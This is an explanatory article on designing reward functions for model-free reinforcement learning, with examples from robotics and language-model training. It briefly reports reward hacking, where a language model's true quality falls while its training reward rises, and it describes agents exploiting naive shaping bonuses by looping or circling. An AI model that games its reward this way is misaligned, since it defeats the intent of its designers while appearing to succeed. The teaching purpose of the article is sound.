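# Writing reward functions by hand or learning them in model-free reinforcement learning

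## What a reward function does in model-free learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to behave by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, describes the promise of the field as steering an agent with rewards and penalties alone, without anyone having to specify how to do the task. Engineers use the method to teach robots to walk and grasp, and AI companies use it to train language models.

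Someone has to supply the reward function, the rule that computes the reward. A person can write it as a formula or a short program, or a computer can fit it to data about what people do and prefer. The choice matters most in model-free reinforcement learning, where the agent improves without a model that predicts what the system will do next. The designer doesn't have to write equations for, say, how a cube slips between two metal fingers, but the reward becomes nearly the only way to convey the designer's intentions to the agent.

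### One robot and one cube

Take a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper, a table, and a cube on the table. The job is to pick the cube up.

The state is everything about the scene that affects what happens next. For the simulated arm in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), the state consisted of the angles and velocities of the joints and the position, rotation and velocity of every object. An action is a command the agent can give at one step. For that arm, it was three numbers for where to move the gripper and one for how far apart to hold the fingers. The dynamics are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and the action. They usually involve some chance, since the same squeeze may hold a cube on one attempt and drop it on the next. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, now almost always a neural network that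 takes the state as input and outputs an action.

After each action the reward function returns a number, $r_t$. The learner's target is the sum of these numbers over a whole attempt, or episode, with later rewards counting for less. This sum is the return:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Andrychowicz and colleagues set it to 0.98, so a reward of 1 adds 0.67 to the return if it arrives 20 steps into the episode and 0.36 if it arrives at 50 steps. An arm that lifts the cube sooner therefore gets a higher return, even though the reward function has no term for speed.

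The discount factor can change which behaviour is best, so choosing it is part of specifying the task. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example of a toy environment with three opening moves and fixed rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the moves are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the agent should take the second. With $\gamma = 0.2$ it should take the first, and an agent that maximises its long-run average reward should take the third.

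### How reward changes behaviour

A simple model-free learner works as follows. It runs the current policy several times from the same starting point. The policy has some randomness in it, so the attempts differ. It adds up the return of each attempt and takes the average. Then it adjusts the network so that the actions in better-than-average attempts become likelier and the actions in worse-than-average attempts become less likely. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the weights of the network, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy and $K$ attempts:

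$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(G_k - \bar{G}\right) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^k \mid s_t^k)$$

The inner sum is the direction in which to change the weights to make attempt $k$ more probable. The bracketed term sets how far to move them and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. The formula does not include the environment's dynamics, which is what "model-free" means in practice. The agent is told how much reward it received, but not which action would have led to more.

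Suppose the arm makes eight attempts and, ignoring discounting, the return is 1 for a lift and 0 otherwise. If one attempt succeeds, the average return is 1/8, so the success has weight 7/8, each failure has weight −1/8, and the policy moves towards what the successful attempt did. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the policy does not change. Devidze (2024) notes in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that an agent that receives no reward signal keeps acting from its current policy until it finds one by chance, which can take a very long time.

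Other model-free algorithms estimate the return that should follow each action in each state, then choose the action with the highest estimate. They get stuck in the same way, because equal rewards produce equal estimates. In an example from Andrychowicz and colleagues, each action flips one switch in a row of $n$ on/off switches, and the reward is −1 at each step until the row matches a target pattern. With more than 40 switches there are over a trillion patterns, and a standard algorithm will never receive anything except −1. In their experiments, a deep Q-network, a widely used algorithm of this type, could solve the task with at most 13 switches. Bonuses for visiting unfamiliar patterns do not help, because the agent already visits many different patterns and there are too many to search. The network can solve the task if the reward is instead minus the number of switches still in the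 wrong position, because every flip then changes the reward.

### The reward and the task metric

A designer can train an agent with a reward that differs from the metric used to judge the result. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated methods for writing rewards, illustrates this with a robot that must pick up a cube and hold it at a given height for two seconds. The task metric is the share of test episodes in which the robot succeeds. The training reward is a sum of terms for reaching, lifting and holding the cube. The reaching term is there to help the robot learn, although reaching is not itself a goal.

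Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, put this as two roles, evaluation and guidance, which conventional practice hands to a single function. Once the roles come apart, choosing a reward becomes an optimisation problem of its own. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, first set it out, and in the notation of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* it reads:

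$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F\left(\mathcal{A}_M(R)\right)\right]$$

The learning procedure $\mathcal{A}$ uses a candidate reward $R$ to train a policy in environment $M$, and the task metric $F$ measures how well that policy performs. The best reward $R^*$ is the candidate in the set $\mathcal{R}$ whose policy scores highest on average. Scores are averaged because training results vary by chance. *RDA* (2026) replaces $F$ with a score for how well the policy's behaviour follows a text or video instruction.

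Scoring a single candidate reward with the formula takes a full training run. The best reward also depends on the learner $\mathcal{A}$ as well as on the task. The designer's own objective is the natural candidate for $R$, and Bratman and colleagues note that no other reward can beat it for an agent with unlimited capability. Real agents are limited, so a different reward may work better for them.

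Singh and colleagues showed how much the best reward can differ from the objective. Their agent lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness, their word for the task metric, for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. They trained a model-free learner under each of 3,240 reward functions. Rewarding the agent only for being fed, which is the literal objective, did very poorly. The best reward also penalized thirst, giving −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry. Fitness peaked at this difference of 0.04, and rewards that put too much weight on thirst kept the agent well watered but low on fitness. With unlimited time, the same algorithm would have found the best policy without the thirst penalty, but the penalty helped it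 learn faster within its lifetime of 75,000 steps.

The effect fades as the agent gets stronger. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) studies an agent that hunts worms in a small maze by planning a fixed number of steps ahead. The agent plans with a learned model, so it is not model-free, but its planning depth is an easy way to vary how limited it is. A bonus for actions the agent had not tried recently helped at intermediate depths, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning would have. At depth eight or more, the agent looked far enough ahead to always see the food, and no added reward improved on the plain objective. A reward that works well for one learner may therefore not work well for a weaker or stronger one.

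### Accuracy and tractability

A usable reward must be both accurate and tractable. It is accurate if the behaviour that maximises the return is the behaviour the designer wants, and tractable if the learner can find that behaviour in the attempts available. Meeting both requirements at once is difficult, for example in grasping.

*Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* (2020) trained a simulated arm to lift a block four centimetres off a desk, and defined two rewards for the job. One is sparse, meaning that it pays only on a rare event: 1 when the arm has completed the lift and 0 otherwise. It is accurate almost by definition. But an untrained arm moving at random will seldom close its fingers on a block, let alone raise it, and the eight failed attempts above are what the learner gets. The other reward is dense, meaning that it gives informative feedback at most steps. With $d$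 for the distance in metres between the centre of the gripper and the centre of the block:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \tanh(10\,d) & \text{while reaching} \\ 1 & \text{once the gripper holds the block} \\ 2.25 & \text{once the block is up} \end{cases}$$

This reward is about 0.005 per step at 30 centimetres, 0.24 at 10 centimetres and 0.71 at 3 centimetres. Eight clumsy attempts now receive different returns, so the algorithm can distinguish the better ones from the rest.

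A distance term makes the reward less accurate. If it is the only term, the best policy is to move the gripper to the block and stay there, leaving the block on the desk. Adding rewards for grasping and lifting makes lifting the block the best policy, but the reward still barely increases just before the lift. A gripper held open around the block already earns close to 1 per step, so closing the fingers adds almost nothing until the gripper lifts the block.

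Dense rewards also have to be computed from quantities that can be measured. For a physical robot, *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) combined a penalty for distance, a bonus for a firm grasp and a bonus for raising the object seven centimetres above the robot's base. Measuring the distance required a depth camera and software to pick out the object by colour. The grasp signal came from the motor, because a gripper that is told to close but cannot close fully has something between its fingers.

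A dense reward can be less accurate than a sparse one without being easier to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a simulated arm to push a box, slide a puck, and pick up a box and place it. With a binary reward, their base algorithm solved none of the three tasks. They then tried several rewards computed from the object's distance to its target, and those also failed on all three. They suspected two causes. First, reducing the distance at each step is a different goal from having the object within a set radius of the target at the end. Second, an unskilled arm that touches the box mostly knocks it the wrong way, which a distance reward penalises, so some agents learned to leave the box alone. The binary reward worked once they added hindsight replay to the learner, which re-examines a failed attempt as though the place where the object ended up had been the target. They tested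 only simple distance formulas with one base algorithm, and they acknowledged that more elaborate rewards had succeeded elsewhere. They added that designing such a reward may be little easier than scripting the behaviour directly.

The clearest proof that an accurate reward can still be hard to learn from comes from language models. The policy is the language model, an action is a piece of text, and the reward usually comes from a reward model, a network fitted to people's judgements of which of two answers is better. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy as the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, and proved that learning can be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model. Learning slows when the reward varies little across the answers the policy is likely to produce. The time needed for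 a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance multiplies the minimum time by ten. The eight equal returns are the limiting case, in which the reward does not vary at all.

They also built such a reward, starting from a strong reward model that stood in for human judgement and shrinking the differences between its scores without changing any ranking. A language model trained on the result improved much more slowly than under less accurate rewards, including one that ranked only 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly but spread its scores far more widely. Over the six reward models they compared, variance correlated at 0.83 with the true improvement after one pass through the data, accuracy on the policy's own answers at −0.28, and an average of the two at 0.94. Accuracy matters more later in training. In long enough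 runs, true quality under the inaccurate rewards levelled off sooner and could fall while the score used for training kept rising. This is one form of reward hacking, which means scoring high on the reward in a way that defeats the designer's intent. Which of four publicly available reward models produced the largest true improvement also depended on the language model being trained.

One solution is to use separate signals to define the objective and to guide learning. *DenseReward* (2026) keeps a simulator's sparse success reward to define the objective and adds a learned estimate of progress, scaled by episode length so that the total progress reward stays comparable to the success reward. On simulated manipulation tasks, the combination matched or beat the success reward alone. Adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping, and one version, potential-based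 shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

Reward functions broadly come from three sources. An engineer can write one as a formula or program and tune it by hand. An automated loop can search for one by training a policy on each candidate and revising those that perform poorly, now usually with a language model proposing the code. Or a reward model can learn one from human demonstrations, comparisons or judgments of success, which is the natural choice when nobody can write $F$ down.

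## Does the difficulty move from modelling the system to writing the reward?

Optimal control is the older way to make a machine move well. An engineer writes equations for the dynamics and a cost that rises with bad states and wasteful actions, then gives both to a numerical solver, which works out the cheapest way to act. A cost is just a reward with the sign reversed. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, writes the problem as follows, with $x$ for the state, $u$ for the action, $e$ for a random disturbance and $f$ for the dynamics:

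$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N} R(x_t, u_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, e_t)$$

Recht treats reinforcement learning as the same problem with $f$ unknown. Model-free methods never estimate $f$ at all, which can save a great deal of work. The argument that the difficulty merely moves holds that much of this work comes back when somebody has to write $R$:

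1. Optimal control needs a model of the dynamics, a cost function and a solver.
2. Model-free learning drops the model.
3. Everything the agent learns about which behaviour is better therefore comes from rewards it has actually received.
4. A planner with a model can also work out the reward for actions that it has never tried, so a plain statement of the goal is more often enough.
5. Without the model, the reward must take over this job. It has to state the goal and also guide the search towards it.
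6. A formula that does both is harder to write than a formula that only states the goal, so some of the effort saved on $f$ reappears in $R$.

In *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017), Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues trained a network to predict how simulated robots move, starting from data on random actions. To choose an action, their program draws many random action sequences, predicts where each one leads, and adds up the reward along each predicted path. It then takes the first action of the best sequence and repeats the process. The network's predictions don't depend on the task, so an engineer can change the reward while the robot is running and get new behaviour without retraining. A simulated four-legged robot followed waypoints this way, although the training data had nothing to do with navigation. A model-free policy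 would need new training for a new reward, but it would usually perform better in the end because errors in the model limit the planner.

Planning provides only part of the guidance an agent needs. A planner that looks 20 steps ahead gets no help from a reward 30 steps away. The worm-hunting agent of Sorg, Singh and Lewis benefited from a bonus until it could plan about eight steps ahead.

### Table tennis and ball paddling

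Kober, Bagnell and Peters described this problem early, in their 2013 survey *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*. They listed four "curses" of robot learning: too many dimensions, expensive real-world trials, inaccurate models, and goal specification. On the last, they wrote that defining a reward is often far simpler than specifying the behaviour itself, but still surprisingly difficult in practice.

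One of their examples is a robot that plays table tennis. The obvious reward is a point for winning a match, but an untrained robot would win so rarely that it might wear out before it learned anything. The reward also has to balance the score against other concerns, since hitting the ball very hard may win points but damage the arm.

Another example is ball paddling, in which a robot bounces a ball attached to its racket by an elastic string. A designer might reward the robot for bringing the ball close to the desired top of its bounce. The robot can then earn a fairly high reward by resting the ball on the racket and lifting it. For the ball-in-a-cup game, the natural reward is whether the ball is in the cup. To make learning feasible, the designers had to use a less intuitive reward that combined distance with information about direction.

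Kober and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the complexity of the reward and the complexity of the learning problem. A one-line reward leaves the learner with a hard search, while a more elaborate reward makes the search easier but is harder to design.

This trade-off also exists in systems that plan with a model. The survey's example is Crusher, an outdoor vehicle whose designers wanted it to balance speed and safety. Over long distances, its planner treated the vehicle as a very simple object moving on a grid, so the designers couldn't express that balance directly. They got remarkably human-like driving by carefully mapping the features of each patch of terrain to a cost. An elaborate cost can therefore make up for a crude model as well as a missing one.

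### What the engineers of walking robots stopped writing

Legged robots are a useful test case because researchers have described both modelling them and writing rewards for them. The usual controller was a chain of modules. One module treated the robot as a point mass on a weightless leg and computed where the foot should land next, another planned the foot's path, and a third moved the joints so that the foot followed it. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, report that highly trained engineers spent months building and tuning such a chain for every new robot, or even for every new manoeuvre.

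They replaced the chain with a neural network, trained it in simulation, and ran it on ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog. The robot followed speed commands with an average error of 0.143 metres per second, compared with 0.231 for the best existing controller. A second network, trained for speed, beat the robot's previous speed record by 25%. A third got the robot back on its feet from all nine starting positions they tried, including one almost upside down.

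The engineers now tuned the cost function and the set of starting states instead of footholds and leg paths. Tuning for walking took about two days for someone who understood both the task and reinforcement learning. Tuning for recovery from a fall took about a week. Getting the robot to stand up was no harder than the other tasks, but it also had to avoid hard impacts, fast-swinging legs and knocks to fragile parts. These concerns were not easy to express in a cost function, and the team revised it several times. The work also took longer partly because the person training this policy had never worked with a real robot.

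If these figures are right, the difficulty moved to writing the reward and shrank from months of work to days. But the figures are the developers' own estimates and leave out the time spent on the simulator.

Kang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) provide more direct evidence in *RL + Model-based Control* that a model and a reward can both guide the policy. They note that learned walking often needs careful reward shaping, with extra terms for smooth actions, low energy use and a stable gait. A hand-written walking reward can have as many as 15 terms. They moved part of this work to a planner, which models the robot as an inverted pendulum of varying height and generates a reference motion for any commanded speed and gait. Their reward has four terms for matching the reference and three to discourage jerky actions, slipping feet and tilting. The same reward worked on two robots of different sizes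 without adjustment. The policy also learned to handle uneven ground, which the pendulum model leaves out.

### Control engineers tune costs too

Optimal control needs a cost function as well, and choosing one takes skill, so some of the supposedly new burden is old. The textbook case is the linear quadratic regulator, which drives a linear system towards a target at the lowest total cost:

$$J = \sum_t \left( x_t^\top Q\, x_t + u_t^\top R\, u_t \right)$$

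Here $x$ is the deviation from the target, and $Q$ and $R$ are matrices of weights. $Q$ determines how heavily the formula penalizes errors, and $R$, which is not a reward here, determines how heavily it penalizes effort. In a simple system where the position error changes by exactly the amount commanded, $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$, and $Q = 1$, the optimal controller removes 62% of the remaining error at each step if $R = 1$, but just under 10% if $R = 100$. Each controller is optimal for its own weights, so the engineer has to decide which one is wanted. A drone with 12 state variables and four motor commands has 16 such weights, even if the engineer ignores all the off-diagonal entries.

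The tuning can be laborious. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) discusses contouring control, a drone-racing method that rewards progress along a planned path and penalises straying from it. A human expert has to tune the balance between the two at the track. Poor settings make the drone crash into gates or fly too slowly, and an earlier team had to give up some speed to make the method reliable.

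So weight tuning predates reinforcement learning, but bad weights have different consequences in the two settings. If the system is linear and the motors can control it, any positive weights give the regulator an exact solution almost at once, and a bad choice produces a sluggish or jerky controller. In model-free learning, a bad choice can also stop the agent from learning anything, and the engineer finds out only after a training run, which took up to eleven hours for Hwangbo and colleagues. The contrast is weaker for nonlinear systems such as racing drones, where the solver isn't guaranteed to find the best solution either.

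### A simulator is also a model

Most robots that use model-free reinforcement learning learn in a simulator, which is a model of the dynamics. Somebody has to write the simulator's equations, even though the learning algorithm doesn't use them.

Modelling ANYmal took serious work. The team took the robot's masses and shapes from its design files and expected errors of up to about 20%, so they trained on 30 randomly varied versions of the robot. The motors were harder to model because each joint contains a spring and several layers of software that add delays. An existing analytical model of these joints had nearly a hundred parameters. The team tuned an analytical model for more than a week, but a policy trained with it could not take a single step on the real robot without falling. They solved the problem by training a small network to predict joint torques, using over a million measurements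 collected in less than four minutes.

Kober and colleagues warned that small modelling errors accumulate until the simulated robot and the real one diverge. Learning directly on the real robot avoids the simulator, but each trial takes time and wears the hardware. They note that this increases the need for a reward that leads quickly to success.

The objection is correct that modelling does not go away, but it becomes a different job. Optimal control needs a model simple enough for a solver to optimise, often in real time, which is why Kang and colleagues reduced a quadruped to a pendulum. A simulator only has to run, so it can be more complex. The one for ANYmal contained 41 collision shapes, abrupt contacts with the ground and a neural network for every joint, and no planner of the time could have handled all this. The simulator is also reusable, so most of the modelling is done once per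 robot, while the reward has to be written for each task. Hwangbo and colleagues used the same framework for walking, sprinting and getting up, and each new task needed only a cost function, a set of starting states and a choice of what to randomise.

### In drone racing, the goal became easier to state

Drone racing seems to contradict the argument. A drone must fly through a series of gates in order, as fast as possible. Computing the fastest route takes hours, so engineers compute it in advance and have a controller follow it. The controller's objective is then to stay close to that route, and it doesn't include lap time.

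Song and colleagues trained a model-free policy with a reward for approaching the next gate. With $g_k$ for the centre of that gate, $p_k$ for the drone's position and $\omega_k$ for its rate of rotation, the reward at each step is:

$$r_k = \lVert g_k - p_{k-1} \rVert - \lVert g_k - p_k \rVert - 0.01\,\lVert \omega_k \rVert$$

The reward subtracts 10 points for a crash and adds 10 for finishing the race. Training took minutes on an ordinary workstation. In the simulator used to design all the methods, the route-following controller had the best average lap, 4.92 seconds, but completed only 44% of its runs. The learned policy averaged 5.14 seconds and completed every run. In a second simulator with more realistic aerodynamics, the learned policy still completed every run, compared with 20% for contouring control and none for the route-following controller. On the physical drone, the route-following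 controller crashed right after launch. The learned policy averaged 5.35 seconds and later beat three professional pilots, helped by near-perfect position data from a motion-capture system.

To find out why, they trained a policy on the route follower's own cost. It tracked the route less accurately than the conventional controller, so learning was not the better optimiser. They then used the same learning algorithm to train one policy to follow the route and another to approach the gates, without the randomised training conditions that might have confused the comparison. Under realistic aerodynamics, the route-following policy failed, while the gate-seeking policy passed every gate. They concluded that reinforcement learning performs better here because "it optimizes a better objective."

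This is good evidence that dropping the solver's requirements can make a goal easier to express. The reward does not have to be smooth or convex, or refer to a planned route. But the gate reward is a dense reward that Song and colleagues class as one of three stand-ins for minimum time. Without discounting, its distance terms add up to roughly the same for a slow lap as for a fast one, so the incentive to fly fast has to come from somewhere else, such as the discount factor. The designers still had to find a formula that would guide the learner, and racing happens to offer an easy one.

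Car racing is similar. According to *Race to Recovery* (2026), the first program to achieve superhuman lap times in the driving simulator Gran Turismo learned from a reward for progress along the track's centreline and a penalty for hitting walls. Contouring controllers had used a planner to optimise essentially the same objective, so control engineers already knew what to reward, and learning let them optimise it directly. Getting up from a fall without breaking anything has no ready-made measure of progress, which may be part of why that task took the ANYmal team a week.

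### Observations, actions and resets

A different complaint is that the argument singles out the reward unfairly. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position*, argue that the main bottleneck is "environment shaping", meaning all the choices that make a task learnable, including what the agent observes, what its actions control, where episodes start, when they end, and the reward. They took three common simulated benchmark tasks, undid one hand-made choice at a time, and retrained. Higher scores are better, and scores in different columns are not comparable.

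| Change to the training set-up | Robot hand | Humanoid | ANYmal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Sparse reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Raw motor torques as actions | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Raw simulator state as observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| No early end to failed episodes | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| A single starting state | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |

For the humanoid, using a sparse reward lowered the score by 31%, while using raw observations lowered it by 100%. The shaped reward was among the less important choices on this task. For the hand, the reward was essential, but so were ending episodes early and varying the starting states.

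The choices also interact. Park and colleagues found that an engineer who improves one part at a time can get stuck at a design that no single change would improve, even though better designs exist. They also tested Eureka, which uses a language model to write and revise reward code, on the ANYmal task. A human design scored 0.973. Eureka scored 0.986 when it designed only the reward and 0.967 when it designed only the observations, but 0.196 when it designed both.

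Later systems have made progress on this. *Agent^2* (2025) prompts a language model to write observation and action spaces from the environment's code. *Designing Observation and Action Models for Efficient Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2026) does the same job by having candidate designs compete. On two robotics benchmarks, agents using its designs learned faster and reached higher final performance than agents using hand-made ones.

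Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, searched for observations and rewards together on five new tasks, and compared this with searching for only one of them. Which mattered more depended on the task. In a grid world where the agent had to place one object next to another, searching for rewards alone reached 19% success, while searching for observations alone reached 99%. When a robot arm had to track a moving point, the reward search reached 70% and the observation search 0%. Only the joint search never failed badly, although it reached just 45% on the arm. Jaswal and colleagues suspect that the joint search gave the arm's policy too many observations.

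These results rule out the claim that reward design is *the* bottleneck. Poor observations or awkward actions make the agent learn slowly or not at all, which the engineer can see in the success rate. A poor reward can have the same effect, but unlike most of the other design choices, it can also produce an agent that quickly learns to do the wrong thing. (Rules for ending episodes are a borderline case, since they affect how much reward a behaviour can collect.) The automated searches do not remove this problem. Jaswal and colleagues had to supply a measure of success for each task, and they acknowledge that the search may become much harder without a reliable one. Park and colleagues likewise assume that someone has already defined the task.

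### The claim that survives

Some of the difficulty does move to the reward. With model-free learning, the engineer no longer has to keep the model simple enough for a solver or build a new controller for every manoeuvre. But the reward has to guide a search as well as define a goal. Someone has to get this right for each new task, and each attempt takes a training run. The total effort may still fall, as it apparently did for ANYmal, and much of the remaining effort goes into simulators, observations and starting states.

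How much of the difficulty moves to writing the reward depends on the task. The reward is simple to write when progress is easy to measure, as in racing, and harder when random behaviour rarely succeeds or when the designer cares about things that are hard to put into a formula, such as not damaging the robot.

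## Writing a reward by hand

Reward design has no agreed best practices. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a 2024 lecture, admits as much and then sketches some candidates. Combined with what robotics teams commonly do, the sketch comes to six steps:

1. Write down the task metric.
2. Turn it into a reward as directly as possible, which usually means a sparse one, and train on that.
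3. If learning stalls, add guidance.
4. Set the weights of the terms against each other.
5. Retrain.
6. Watch what the policy does, revise the reward and go round again.

Many designers start at step 3. Knox advises specifying how to measure outcomes and letting the agent work out how to achieve them.

### Deciding what to measure

A first list of objectives usually mixes ends with means. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) suggest asking why each item matters, then asking the same of the answers, until only ends are left. For a self-driving car, the first list might include avoiding traffic, roadworks and tolls. The first two save time and the third saves money, so time and money go on the final list, along with collisions and passenger discomfort. A reward for avoiding traffic would lead the car to take a half-hour detour around a five-minute jam.

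Each end then needs a measure that a computer can calculate, which is easy for time and money. For collisions, Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk, and for discomfort, a satisfaction score from the passenger. If a measure is easy to game, they advise adding others, so that gaming all of them at once would require roughly the behaviour the designer wanted. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out that even a perfect learner is only as good as the metric it optimises, so this step deserves more care than it usually gets.

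Knox recommends rewards whose sum has a plain meaning. If the reward is −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal, the return is minus the number of steps taken. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, the expected return is the probability of winning. Discounting obscures these meanings, so Knox would leave it out of the definition of any task that has an end, even if the learning algorithm uses it internally. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a driving program that acts ten times a second gives an event 23 seconds away a tenth of its full weight and an event a minute away about 0.2%, so for most of the trip, arriving at the destination would hardly affect the return.

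### When a success signal is enough

A direct translation of the metric can be very short. The robot policy in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) learns from one label per episode, which records whether the robot succeeded. With $T$ for the last step, the reward is:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the robot succeeded} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if } t = T \text{ and it failed} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

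The same formula works for almost any task, and it rewards speed as well as success. Its one constant, the failure penalty $C_{\text{fail}}$, has to be large. A success after 500 steps scores −500, while a failure after 50 steps scores −50 minus $C_{\text{fail}}$. If $C_{\text{fail}}$ were below 450, the robot would score higher by failing quickly.

Rewards like this used to be a poor bet for robots, because an untrained arm almost never succeeds. Many robot policies now start from a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. Developers first train it to imitate recorded demonstrations and use reinforcement learning afterwards to improve it. By then it often succeeds some of the time. That matters a great deal to a learner that compares eight attempts and learns nothing when all eight earn the same:

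| Success rate of the current policy | Chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 30% | 94% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 95% | 34% |
| 99% | 8% |

In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) tested the favourable part of this range, using a pretrained model with 3.3 billion parameters on four simulated tasks where it already succeeded 10–30% of the time. Training with success as the only reward raised its success rate to 90%. A denser reward, computed by training a classifier to tell successful episodes from failed ones, reached 90% in about half as many steps.

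Rewarding only success was less reliable in other experiments. On a physical arm, Tsao and colleagues started from a policy trained on more than 60,000 recorded trajectories and had a person signal each success. The arm slowly learned to cover a knife with a cloth, but it did not improve at putting corn in a pot or opening a drawer. It learned both of those tasks with the denser reward. In *Where Success Breaks* (2026), training with a binary reward also failed to converge reliably on simulated tasks in which the object's starting position varied. A reward that also depended on how efficiently the robot succeeded led to faster learning and higher final success on every task.

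The bottom rows of the table show a different problem. Once a policy nearly always succeeds, its attempts again earn the same reward and learning stops. *PolicyTrim* (2026) describes this in methods that compare attempts in groups, and notes that a binary reward also gives slow and fast successes the same score. It adds a reward for saving steps. In *SRPO*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from failed attempts by using the successful ones in the same batch to estimate how much progress each failure made.

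These results weaken the claim that reward design is a bottleneck, because here demonstrations provide most of the guidance. The reward is only one bit, success or failure, which a person can supply by watching. The effort has gone instead into collecting tens of thousands of demonstrations and deciding what counts as a success. That bit doesn't measure anything else the designer cares about, such as how hard the gripper squeezes.

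Another way to keep a sparse reward is to relabel failed attempts with the goal they happened to reach, as hindsight replay does. This works when the goal can vary, as a position can, and a program can recompute the reward for any goal. It does not help with an objective like not damaging the gripper, because damaging the gripper does not count as success at a related task. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this relabelling is not reward shaping, because it relabels the task signal without adding to it.

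### Guidance that cancels out

If the agent still learns nothing, the designer has to add guidance, which can change the task if done carelessly. Suppose an agent starts in a corridor four cells from the goal, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and all other rewards are 0. An agent that walks straight to the goal receives the reward on its fourth step, for a return of $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$.

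To speed things up, the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step that brings the agent closer. Walking to the goal now earns

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.729 \approx 4.17,$$

where the last term is the original prize. But an agent that steps forward, steps back and repeats this forever collects the bonus on every other step:

$$1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81} \approx 5.26$$

The best policy is now to never arrive.

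In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

The cure is to charge for a step back whatever the designer pays for a step forward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper behind the slides, found the general form. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which should be higher in more promising states. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the usual reward plus

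$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The proof that this is safe takes one line. Add up the extra rewards over an episode of $T$ steps, with the usual discounting:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with the same discount, added at the end of one step and subtracted at the start of the next, so the two cancel. That leaves $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to zero as $T$ grows. If the episode ends, the designer makes that term zero by setting the final state's potential to zero. The remaining term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, depends only on where the agent started. It shifts every policy's expected return from that state by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change,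 and a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

In the corridor, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal. A step forward from the start pays $0.9 \times (-3) + 4 = 1.3$, and the step back pays $0.9 \times (-4) + 3 = -0.6$. Discounted, the loop is worth $1.3 - 0.54 = 0.76$. Standing still for two steps pays 0.4 each time, and $0.4 + 0.36$ is also 0.76, so the loop gains the agent nothing. Over a whole episode the returns are:

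| Behaviour | Goal reward only | With the naive bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still forever | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Step forward and back forever | 0 | 5.26 | 4.00 |
| Walk to the goal | 0.73 | 4.17 | 4.73 |

The potential adds exactly 4 to every row, which is minus the potential of the starting cell.

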